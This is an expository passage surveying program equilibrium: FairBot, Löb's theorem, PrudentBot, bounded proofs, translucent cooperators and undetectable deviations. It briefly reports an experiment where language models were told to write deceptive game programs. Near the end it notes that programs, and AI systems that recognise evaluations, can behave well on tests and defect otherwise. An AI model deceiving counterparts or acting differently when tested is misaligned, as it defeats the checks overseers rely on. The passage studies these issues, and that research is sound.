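The proof generalises CliqueBot. The players all submit the same program, which assigns each of them a part in the agreed outcome and holds anyone who submits a different program to her minimum payoff. For example, the program might be: if the other program is identical to this one, player 1 cooperates with probability 1/2 and player 2 cooperates for certain; otherwise, defect. Player 1 expects (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 and player 2 expects (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Player 2 would get at most 1 by submitting a different program, so even this lopsided arrangement is an equilibrium.

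In a repeated game, players deter each other from deviating by threatening to defect in later rounds. Here the threat is part of the program, so one round is enough. The theorem doesn't determine which of the many equilibria the players should choose, and player 2 has an obvious reason to prefer a different program text.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

A less fragile program would ignore how the other program is written and respond to what it does. It could run the other program and copy the result, but if both programs do this, each starts a simulation of the other, which starts another simulation, and neither ever finishes. (Oesterheld's earlier *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids the regress with a program that sometimes cooperates without simulating anything.)

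Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch's version checks every possible proof up to a fixed length of k characters, so the search always ends.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because CooperateBot's code has only one possible output, so there is a short proof that it cooperates. FairBot defects against DefectBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements, because then there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

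When FairBot meets FairBot, both programs cooperate, provided that k is large enough. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. The result is surprising because each program cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it looks as though both searches must run out and both programs must defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that in later presentations to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% predicted defection even after five minutes of discussion.

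### Löb's theorem

The proof uses Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to systems for proving statements about whole numbers, such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard set of axioms. If such a system can prove the sentence "if this system contains a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself.

This is surprising because the sentence looks harmless. Most people would agree that if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, is provable in Peano Arithmetic, then it is true. But if Peano Arithmetic could prove that conditional, then by Löb's theorem it could prove the Riemann hypothesis. In general, a system can prove that a statement's provability implies its truth only if it can prove the statement itself.

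Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". Suppose there is a proof of P short enough for the programs to find. Then each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and P is true. This argument uses only the programs' code, so the proof system can carry it out and prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

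You can also see how the proof gets started without either program going first. Critch and colleagues outline the argument behind Löb's theorem for this case:

1. Construct a sentence S that means "if S is provable, both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose that S is provable. Anyone who has a proof of S can also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof. Together with S, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
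3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, they find it and cooperate. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what S means, so we have now proved S.
4. Since S is provable, both programs cooperate.

There is no matching argument for mutual defection, because nothing in FairBot's code responds to a proof that the other program defects. Critch and colleagues call FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also study CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects only if it can prove that the other program will defect. By the same use of Löb's theorem, two CupodBots prove that they will defect, and so they do, even though CupodBot seems more generous than FairBot. They get 1 each, while two FairBots get 2 each.

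Two separately written FairBots cooperate even if their source code differs. Barasz and colleagues give a version of the argument for this case. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. A proof of A would make B true, and a proof of B would make A true, so a proof of both would make both true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of both. The two programs can be in different languages, and their proof systems can differ as long as they share a suitable core.

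Oesterheld shows that the same kind of tolerance extends to programs built on different principles. FairBot cooperates with a program that looks for a proof of the weaker claim "if I cooperate, you will", and with Oesterheld's own simulation-based program. None of them cooperates with CliqueBot, whose text differs from all of theirs. He notes that these more robust programs aren't enough to prove the general form of Tennenholtz's folk theorem, which covers games with any number of players. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* therefore claims too much when it derives the general theorem from FairBot.

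### How long the search has to be

Barasz and colleagues prove their results for idealised agents that can find proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two FairBots cooperate whenever k, the limit on proof length, is above some threshold, but it doesn't give a usable value for that threshold.

The limit on proof length can change the outcome even in simple cases. A CupodBot that checks only proofs of up to 10 characters can't prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

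If a program searches for a proof by checking every possible text in alphabetical order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search makes no difference to their theorem. If the programmers arrange for the right proof to come first, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. That is fair, but someone must already have found that proof, and it has to fit the details of both programs. Getting two such programs to cooperate on an ordinary computer using a practical proof search was still on their list of open problems in 2022.

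### Programs that exploit unconditional cooperators

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. CliqueBot is unexploitable too, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate in return.

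The causal decision theorist's argument for defecting against a twin seems to apply equally to two FairBots running in separate rooms. Critch answers that no program ever defects while FairBot cooperates with it, so the payoff of 3 was never available. The causal link that matters comes earlier, when each program reads the other's code. (Whether a causal decision theorist would submit FairBot in the first place is a separate question.)

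However, FairBot passes up easy gains. It gets 2 from CooperateBot when it could get 3 at no risk, since CooperateBot will cooperate whatever it does. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- the other program cooperates with PrudentBot
- the other program defects against DefectBot

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both, so PrudentBot cooperates with it. The table shows each program's payoff against four opponents when proofs can be any length.

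| Opponent | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 |

If all four opponents are equally common, FairBot averages 1.75 and PrudentBot averages 2. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate.

PrudentBot runs its second test in a stronger system than Peano Arithmetic, one that adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but Peano Arithmetic can't prove that any statement lacks a proof. This is because an inconsistent system proves everything, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Peano Arithmetic can't rule out that it is inconsistent. Without the added axiom, PrudentBot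 couldn't cooperate with copies of itself.

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues show that if a program of this logical type checks only how its opponent treats it, and it achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. A program could cooperate only with programs it can prove cooperate with CooperateBot. It would cooperate with FairBot, which would get 2, and defect against PrudentBot, which would get 1. Because a program can reward or punish any feature of another's code, Barasz and colleagues found serious obstacles to defining a best program. How much a program gains from exploiting CooperateBot depends on how often it meets CooperateBot and on how other programs treat those that exploit it.

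### Outcomes checked by computer

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, chose one proof system and wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They settled what happens when FairBot plays CupodBot, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length, so FairBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0.

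CupodBot is FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout, which suggests an argument from symmetry. Critch and colleagues had guessed the right answer but saw a gap in that argument, because swapping the words in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a proof system that treats the two words alike. Its axioms specify that one word stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which. Swapping the words throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

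So swapping the words in both programs also swaps both of their moves. When FairBot plays CupodBot, the swap turns each program into the other, which leaves the same match with the players' positions exchanged. Their moves must therefore be opposite. Since FairBot is unexploitable, it can't cooperate while CupodBot defects, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a claim by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". Critch and colleagues had stated that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against everyone, given a large enough proof limit. An "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false, so a proof that the program will defect also proves the statement it looks for. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect, and by Löb's theorem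 one exists.

PrudentBot does less well when the length of proofs is limited. To cooperate with FairBot, it has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof about DefectBot fails, and that proof may be longer than the limit. Duclaux and colleagues show the difficulty with a program that looks for a proof that it will defect against itself, cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so the search fails and the program defects. A proof that the search fails would also show that the program defects, so it must be too long for the search to find.

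Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to bounded programs. Their result for FairBot playing itself does, but whether a bounded PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, or even with itself, depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be.

Duclaux and colleagues then asked which programs would be worth submitting from a set of eight, which included CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and CupodBot. They used slightly different payoffs: 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Allowing players to choose their programs at random, they found three groups of equilibria:

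- In one group, both players always cooperate and get 2 each.
- A single mixed equilibrium leads to mutual cooperation with probability 11/18 and gives each player 1.5.
- In the remaining group, both always defect and get 0.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits FairBot with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. The 1/9 is easy to derive for mixtures of FairBot, CooperateBot (with probability c) and TitForTatBot (with probability t). DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the other two, so it would earn more than the 2 from mutual cooperation unless c is at most 2/3. Another program, OBot, gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from FairBot, so 2c + 3t must be at most 2. Together these conditions limit c + t to 8/9, and FairBot makes up the rest. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can be included only because FairBot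 is likely enough to make exploiting them unprofitable.

To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. With the eight programs, every randomly chosen starting mixture led to full cooperation. In some runs only FairBot survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. With ten programs, 97.5% of starting mixtures led to full cooperation. These figures assume one answer to the open question about proof lengths, which affects two of the pairings among the eight programs. Under the opposite answer, 95.9% of starting mixtures of the eight programs still led to full cooperation.

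This is good evidence that FairBot can spread within such a set, but the researchers chose the sets, and different sets could change the result. They took some of the programs from a tournament that Alex Mennen ran on the forum LessWrong in 2013, in which people submitted programs that could read each other's code.

### Programs written by language models

Most of this literature studies programs that researchers wrote to illustrate a point. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had large language models write the programs instead.

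The researchers first tested whether models could read strategic code. Given one of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and replaced the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they also scrambled every other name in the code. The models did noticeably worse on programs that make random choices.

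In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Every program received its opponent's code as input, and before writing a new program the model could look at the opponent's program from the previous stage. Some players were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten matches of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and ten of the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and hurt the other player by taking coins of that player's colour.

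All three kinds of player generally scored highest against honest players. The deceptive players made the most attempts at exploitation, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to model a population in which successful types spread. In the Coin Game, players who simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest players was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

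The experiment provides only weak evidence about program equilibrium. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Players can sustain a good deal of cooperation that way over ten rounds without reading any code. A single-round game would be a better test, because a program could respond to its opponent only by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which agents that could see each other's inner workings learned by trial and error and failed to settle on cooperation, so ordinary learners may never find a cooperative equilibrium even if one exists.

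### Who guarantees that the program is the real one?

A common objection is that this is no longer the Prisoner's Dilemma. Somebody has to guarantee that the program you show is the program that runs, and players with access to a trusted third party could just sign an enforceable contract.

The program game is a different game from the original Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection still dominates. The guarantee that each player runs the program they show is also essential. If you could show CliqueBot and run DefectBot, you would get 3 from anyone who had submitted CliqueBot, and the other player would have the same opportunity. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can always make undetectable deviations (changes in what an agent does that don't change what others can see of it), then a pair of programs can sustain only the pure-strategy equilibria of the original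 game.

But the guarantor has much less to do than a contract enforcer. She only checks that a text matches a running program. She doesn't have to know the payoffs, decide whether anyone broke a promise, or punish anybody, because the programs themselves defect against opponents that don't qualify. Critch and colleagues describe how two organisations might do something similar. Each inspects the other's policies, culture and staff, and both sign a statement that each will cooperate once it knows the other will. The statement isn't a contract and adds no penalty. It works only if the organisations are disposed to act that way, which the inspections are meant to establish.

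Newcomb's problem and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma also depend on guarantees. In Newcomb's problem the predictor is stipulated to be reliable, and in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma the twins are stipulated to know that they reason alike. If program games are unrealistic because of what they assume, the same objection applies to these two problems.

The more serious doubt is how often anyone could give such a guarantee. When LaVictoire announced *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* on LessWrong, a commenter remarked that people mostly cooperate because of kinship, repeated dealings or reputation, and will rarely meet a stranger whose source code they can reliably read. Critch regards reading another player's code as an extreme scenario for two humans but trivial for computer systems. Sending a file is trivial, but none of the theorems about FairBot solves the separate problem of showing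 that the computer at the other end is running that file and nothing else.

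## How much must an agent reveal for others to cooperate with it?

FairBot and CliqueBot read every line of the other player's program. People, firms and most computer systems learn much less about one another. They may notice a facial expression, hear about a past deal or run a few tests. This limited information can be enough for cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as switching to defection is likely enough to change what the other player sees.

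### Translucent cooperators

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for her given what the others do, so she always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she believes is also a constrained maximiser, and defects against everyone else. If all dispositions are visible, constrained maximisers get 2 from one another, and straightforward maximisers never get more than 1.

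Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes two arguments that Gauthier compares about such transparent agents. In the argument he accepts, the other players can see an agent's disposition and won't cooperate with a straightforward maximiser, so she gets 1. They cooperate with a constrained maximiser with probability y, so she expects 2y + (1 − y) = 1 + y. The argument he rejects holds the other players' conduct fixed, so they cooperate with a straightforward maximiser with probability y too. She then expects 3y + (1 − y) = 1 + 2y, which makes it seem better to be straightforward.

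This resembles the dispute over Newcomb's problem, except that here your visible disposition affects the others by ordinary causation. A causal decision theorist who could choose her disposition in advance would agree with Gauthier about which to choose, but she would disagree with him when the time came to act, because he thinks it rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to adopt.

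Gauthier didn't think people were transparent, only translucent, so he asked how well they would have to read one another. Suppose that:

- a share r of the population are constrained maximisers
- two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect
- a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for one of her own kind with probability q, and he exploits her

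Everyone gets 1 from mutual defection. On top of that, a constrained maximiser gains 1 when she cooperates with another and loses 1 when someone exploits her, while a straightforward maximiser gains 2 when he exploits someone. Their expected payoffs are:

- constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward: 1 + 2rq

The constrained maximiser does better when rp > (1 + r)q, which is the same as p/q > 1 + 1/r.

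| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| One half | 3 |
| One quarter | 5 |
| One tenth | 11 |

Gauthier states the condition more generally. He sets the payoff from exploiting someone at 1 and the payoff to the victim at 0, and writes u″ for mutual cooperation and u′ for mutual defection. Constrained maximisers then do better when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′ / [r(u″ − u′)]

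Dividing the payoffs used here by 3 gives u″ = 2/3 and u′ = 1/3, and his formula reduces to 1 + 1/r.

The condition depends on the ratio of p to q, so it can be met even when visibility is low, and high visibility doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a population is split evenly between the two dispositions. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time and mistakenly cooperate with straightforward maximisers 40% of the time, they earn 1.25, while straightforward maximisers earn 1.40. If those rates are 3% and 0.5%, cooperation is rare, but constrained maximisers earn slightly more, 1.0125 against 1.005.

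It's less clear that anyone can treat p and q as fixed. A straightforward maximiser gains whenever q rises, so he has a reason to learn to look like a constrained maximiser.

### Signs of honesty

The economist Robert Frank looked for signs of honesty that a dishonest person couldn't easily copy. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* (1987) treats honesty as a trait that other people detect through imperfect signals. As Wärneryd summarises the argument in *Observable Strategies* (2009), evolution would have favoured physical characteristics that reliably signal a person's disposition. Emotions are the obvious candidates, because a person who would feel terrible about cheating has a motive not to cheat, and feelings are visible and hard to fake.

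A much simpler version of this idea shows how imperfect signals affect a population. In it, half of all honest people blush in a way that no dishonest person can imitate, and the other half look just like dishonest people. Anyone can refuse a deal, in which case both people get 1. Honest people cooperate whenever they deal, and dishonest people defect. An honest person can therefore expect to gain from a deal only if the other person is more likely than not to be honest.

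If the share of honest people, r, is below two thirds, somebody who doesn't blush is probably dishonest, so honest people deal only with blushers. Two honest people then do business only if both blush, so honest people earn 1 + r/4 on average, while dishonest people earn 1. If r is above two thirds, somebody who doesn't blush is probably honest, so honest people deal with everyone. They then earn 2r on average, while dishonest people earn 1 + 2r.

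So honesty spreads while it is rare and declines once it is common, and the population settles at about two thirds honest. Gauthier's p and q vary in this model, because people become less careful as the population becomes more trustworthy.

Some evidence suggests that people can read one another in this way. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) describes experiments by Frank in which strangers talked for 30 minutes before playing and then predicted each other's moves quite accurately. About 84% made the same move they expected from the other player. Both accuracy and cooperation were lower when they talked for only ten minutes. The paper also cites a survey of 37 experiments in which communication raised cooperation by roughly 40%, although talking can do that through promises and friendliness without revealing anyone's character.

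The results of a television game they describe are less encouraging. Two contestants talked for several minutes and then chose whether to share a pot of money or try to take all of it. If both tried to take it, both got nothing. Contestants cooperated 42% of the time, and both did so in 21% of games, compared with the 17.6% you would expect if their choices were unrelated. So cooperators faced another cooperator half the time, and defectors faced one about 36% of the time. If the pots were of similar size, defectors took home about 36% of the pot on average and cooperators took home 25%. The contestants could tell cooperators from defectors a little better than chance, but not well enough to make cooperating more profitable than defecting.

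### Why nobody can see a complete strategy

Gauthier compares only two dispositions, and Wärneryd asks why he leaves out the others. An agent could also cooperate with everyone, or only with straightforward maximisers. Once those two dispositions are included, a constrained maximiser needs a rule for meeting each of them, so the original description of her was incomplete. Adding those rules creates more dispositions, which makes the description incomplete again.

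No set can contain every complete strategy, because a complete strategy would have to specify a move against every complete strategy. If there were N of them, each would be a list of N moves, and with two moves to choose from there are 2^N such lists, which is always more than N. The same problem arises for infinite sets. For any proposed set of strategies, you can define a new one that responds to each strategy s in the set with the opposite of what s does against itself. The new strategy differs from each s in its response to s, so the set didn't contain every strategy.

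No game can therefore let players use every logically possible strategy and also see each other's strategies perfectly. Program games avoid the contradiction by allowing only programs as strategies. Wärneryd instead restricts what players see. Each strategy belongs to one of a few classes, and a player observes only the class of the other's strategy.

With two classes, red and blue, a complete strategy is a pair of moves. The strategy "cd" means "cooperate with red, defect against blue", and cc, dc and dd are defined likewise. In the first colouring, cd is red and the other three are blue. If both players choose cd, each sees red and cooperates, and both get 2. If one player switches to any other strategy, she turns blue, the other player defects, and she gets at most 1. So both playing cd is an equilibrium.

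In this example the colour red identifies cd exactly, much as CliqueBot identifies its own text, but cooperation doesn't require this. If cc and cd are both red, and dc and dd are both blue, a pair of cd players is still in equilibrium. One of them could switch to cc without the other noticing, but she would gain nothing, because cc also cooperates with red players. Her opponent doesn't need to know which strategy she is using, only that it cooperates with players of his colour.

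Wärneryd proves that coarse observation of this kind can support almost everything that full observation can. In any two-player game with finitely many moves, if feasible payoffs give each player more than the other could hold them to, some system of classes has an equilibrium with payoffs as close to those as you like. The proof constructs the classes to fit the payoffs, so it doesn't show that the classes people can observe would work.

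### Learning the other player's strategy some of the time

Bachi and colleagues studied games in which both players choose their strategies at the same time and can't change them afterwards. Each player then correctly learns the other's strategy with probability p, and otherwise learns nothing. A strategy specifies what to do whether or not the player learns the other's.

They call one family of strategies "nice". A nice player cooperates if she learns that the other player has chosen exactly the same strategy, and defects if she learns that he has chosen anything else. If she learns nothing, she cooperates with probability q. (This q has nothing to do with Gauthier's.)

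The most trusting version always cooperates when it learns nothing. Two players who use it always cooperate and get 2 each. If you switch to unconditional defection, the other player detects this with probability p and you get 1, and otherwise you get 3. Your expected payoff is p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, which is no better than 2 if p is at least 1/2. In Bachi and colleagues' example, a lone defector gets 4 and mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/3.

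This is Gauthier's condition again. Everyone in the population is a conditional cooperator, so r is 1 and the ratio must be at least 2. Cooperators always cooperate with each other, and a defector escapes notice with probability 1 − p, so 1/(1 − p) must be at least 2. The players don't have to be good at recognising cooperators, as long as they give each other the benefit of the doubt and catch defectors often enough.

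Below the threshold, some cooperation is still possible if nice players are less trusting. With the payoffs used here, each player can cooperate with a total probability of at most 2p. If p is 1/4, each can cooperate half the time and expect a payoff of 1.5. Bachi and colleagues also prove that if the two players' chances of learning are independent, better observation never removes an equilibrium payoff from this model, because players who learn more can always respond as if they had learned less.

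Two of the model's assumptions make cooperation easier. Players never receive a false signal, which rules out the impostors Gauthier worried about. They also can't reconsider after the conversation, although someone who has just learned that the other player will cooperate would want to.

### One number for similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022), each player submits a program that receives a single number measuring how different the two programs are. The number might come from a mediator, or from knowing that both programs derive from the same code.

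A simple program of this type cooperates if the number is at or below its threshold and defects if it is above. Let the number be the distance between the two programs' thresholds plus noise, which is drawn separately for each program and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

Suppose you lower your threshold to 0.9, so that you defect more often. The distance is now 0.1. Your program cooperates if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, which happens 80% of the time. The other program cooperates if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 1, which happens 90% of the time. On the payoffs used here, cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2. On average, you gain 0.2 from defecting 20% of the time and lose 0.2 from the other player defecting 10% of the time, so you break even. If his cooperation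 raised your payoff by 3, you would be worse off by 0.1. Either way, you have no reason to lower the threshold, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

The result depends on the type of noise. With bell-shaped noise and the payoffs used here, equilibrium thresholds can't be higher than the most likely value of the noise, so the players cooperate at most half the time. Programs that never cooperate are also in equilibrium with each other, whatever the noise.

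A cruder signal can support a wider range of outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a measure with only two values, 0 and 1, can sustain any outcome that full access to the source code can. The measure returns 0 if both players have submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, and each agreed program punishes the other player when it receives a 1. But whoever provides this measure has to read both programs and know what the players agreed, so the provider does the checking that CliqueBot does for itself.

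A more natural measure of similarity narrows the range of outcomes and helps to avoid the lopsided arrangements that are possible when players can read all the code. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games in which each player's move adds a separate amount to each payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. They assume that the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for exact copies and reveals little about programs that are very different. Under these assumptions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff, because a player who got less could do better by copying the other's program.

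Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a version of the game in which cooperating and defecting are themselves complicated functions to learn. Each network received −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. When two randomly initialised networks took turns learning to respond to each other, cooperation failed in all 26 runs, with an average payoff of −5.26. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks, 26 of 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The pairs cooperated almost fully at the start, but less as they trained against each other. So networks can keep some of the cooperation that prior training sets up, but they rarely learn to cooperate without it.

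*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) instead builds similarity into the definition of equilibrium. A player who considers changing her strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, mutual cooperation is stable when b is at least 1/2. A timeless decision theorist uses the same threshold when b is her probability of sharing a computation with the other player. In any such two-player equilibrium, each player gets at least the payoff from the best shared strategy, minus 1 − b times the gap between her highest and lowest possible payoffs. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a b of 0.9 guarantees each player at least 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. However, some symmetric games have such an equilibrium when b is exactly 1 but none when b is strictly between 0 and 1, so even very close similarity doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

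### Programs that receive a belief

Duclaux and colleagues describe all these degrees of visibility within one framework. Each program receives a belief about the other, which is a list of possible programs with a probability for each. A transparency map specifies which belief each submitted program produces. If every program produces certainty about itself, the result is the ordinary program game. If all programs produce the same belief, the players learn nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the original game.

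The paper adapts FairBot to this setting. For each candidate on the list of programs it might be facing, the new program searches for a proof that the candidate would cooperate if it knew for certain that it was facing the new program. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates that pass and cooperates if the total is at least α, the caution parameter. With α at 0.8, it cooperates if it is at least 80% sure that it is facing a program that passes.

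Unlike FairBot, this program can be exploited. Its proofs are sound, but they are about the programs on the list, and the actual opponent may not be one of those that passed.

Suppose there are only two programs: Keeper, which cooperates if it gives a probability of at least α to facing another Keeper, and Impostor, which always defects. If the transparency map produces the same belief for both, "50% Keeper, 50% Impostor", then no value of α makes cooperation stable. If α is 1/2 or less, Keeper cooperates with both programs, so you can replace your Keeper with Impostor and get 3 instead of 2. If α is above 1/2, Keeper never cooperates.

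Now suppose the map is better but still unreliable. Keeper produces the belief "80% Keeper", and Impostor produces "20% Keeper". With α at 0.7, two Keepers cooperate and get 2 each, while a player who switches to Impostor gets 1. The programs are still unsure what they are facing, but switching now lowers the other player's belief below the threshold.

### Undetectable deviations

Under the first of these two maps, switching from Keeper to Impostor is an undetectable deviation. In general, a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program she might submit, every belief it might receive and every possible move, there is a program that looks the same to the other player and makes that move when it receives that belief.

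If both players have them, pairs of programs can sustain only the original game's pure-strategy Nash equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues give a short proof:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but your move isn't your best reply to the other player's move.
2. Some look-alike of your program makes the best reply when it receives the belief that your program is about to receive.
3. If you submit the look-alike, the other program receives the same belief as before and makes the same move.
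4. You have gained, so the two programs weren't in equilibrium after all.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this leaves only mutual defection, even if only one player's deviations are undetectable. The argument shows that she defects. The other player then defects too, because he would get 0 by cooperating and can guarantee himself 1 by always defecting.

The proof doesn't depend on how many facts a player reveals. You can see this by colouring Wärneryd's four strategies in two different ways, each with two red strategies and two blue ones.

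| Red | Blue | What the colour reveals | Can two chosen strategies sustain cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cc, cd | dc, dd | whether the strategy cooperates with red | Yes |
| cc, dd | cd, dc | whether the strategy ignores colour | No |

Each colouring reveals one yes-or-no fact about how the player decides. But in the lower row, every strategy shares its colour with one that makes the opposite move. A player cooperating under cc can switch to dd and stay red, and one cooperating under cd can switch to dc and stay blue.

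To get others to cooperate, you need to reveal only enough to rule out the act that they fear. If you published 999 lines of a 1,000-line program but hid the last, which can reverse the output, nobody would have a reason to cooperate with you. It would be enough to prove that your program cooperates with any program that carries the same guarantee. You could keep everything else private, including the seed for any random choices, as long as nothing hidden could undo the guarantee.

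Wärneryd doubts evolved signs of honesty for the same reason. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, a defector with a green beard would do better than any of them. Frank's argument works only if the blush is part of what makes a person honest, so that nobody can have one without the other.

Tests have a similar weakness. If the other player has seen your program run only on test cases, the program can behave well on those and defect everywhere else. Testing deters defection only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test. Duclaux and colleagues note that AI systems that can tell when they are being evaluated raise the same worry.

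The theorem covers only players who each settle on a single program, and some cooperation can return if they randomise. In the lower row of the table, for example, each player could use dd with probability 1/2, dc with probability 3/8 and cd with probability 1/8. Each of these strategies then earns 1.25, while cc would earn 0.25, so neither player can gain by changing. Cooperation survives because you don't know which colour you will face, and neither blue strategy defects against both colours. Randomising wouldn't help if every strategy had a look-alike that defected against everything, because you could replace each strategy in your mixture with its look-alike and the other player would cooperate with you just as much.

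### How much transparency the experiments required

Duclaux and colleagues also measured the effects of partial transparency. They adapted the eight programs from their full-transparency study to receive beliefs, and kept that study's payoffs. Those payoffs favour cooperation more than the ones used here, because mutual cooperation is worth 2 more than mutual defection in their study and only 1 more here.

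Two kinds of map, behavioural and syntactic, blur the programs' view of each other. Under both, a program's belief gives the most weight to its actual opponent and less to programs that differ more from it. Behavioural maps measure this difference by counting how many of the eight possible opponents two programs treat differently. Syntactic maps count the edits needed to turn one program's text into the other's.

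To put both on one scale, the researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a map removes. Eight equally likely programs give three bits of uncertainty, so a map that removes one bit has a transparency of 1/3. The researchers varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 at several levels of caution. For each combination, they listed the equilibria and simulated evolving populations, as they had for full transparency.

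In the main results, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at some critical level of transparency and remains one at every higher level.

| Caution (α) | Critical transparency, behavioural | Critical transparency, syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency increases. With behavioural maps and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 full cooperation is possible, and every simulated population reaches it. Throughout the table, all populations cooperate fully at or above the critical level. Below it they end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges under the behavioural maps, where populations cycle without settling and mutual cooperation occurs about 20% of the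 time.

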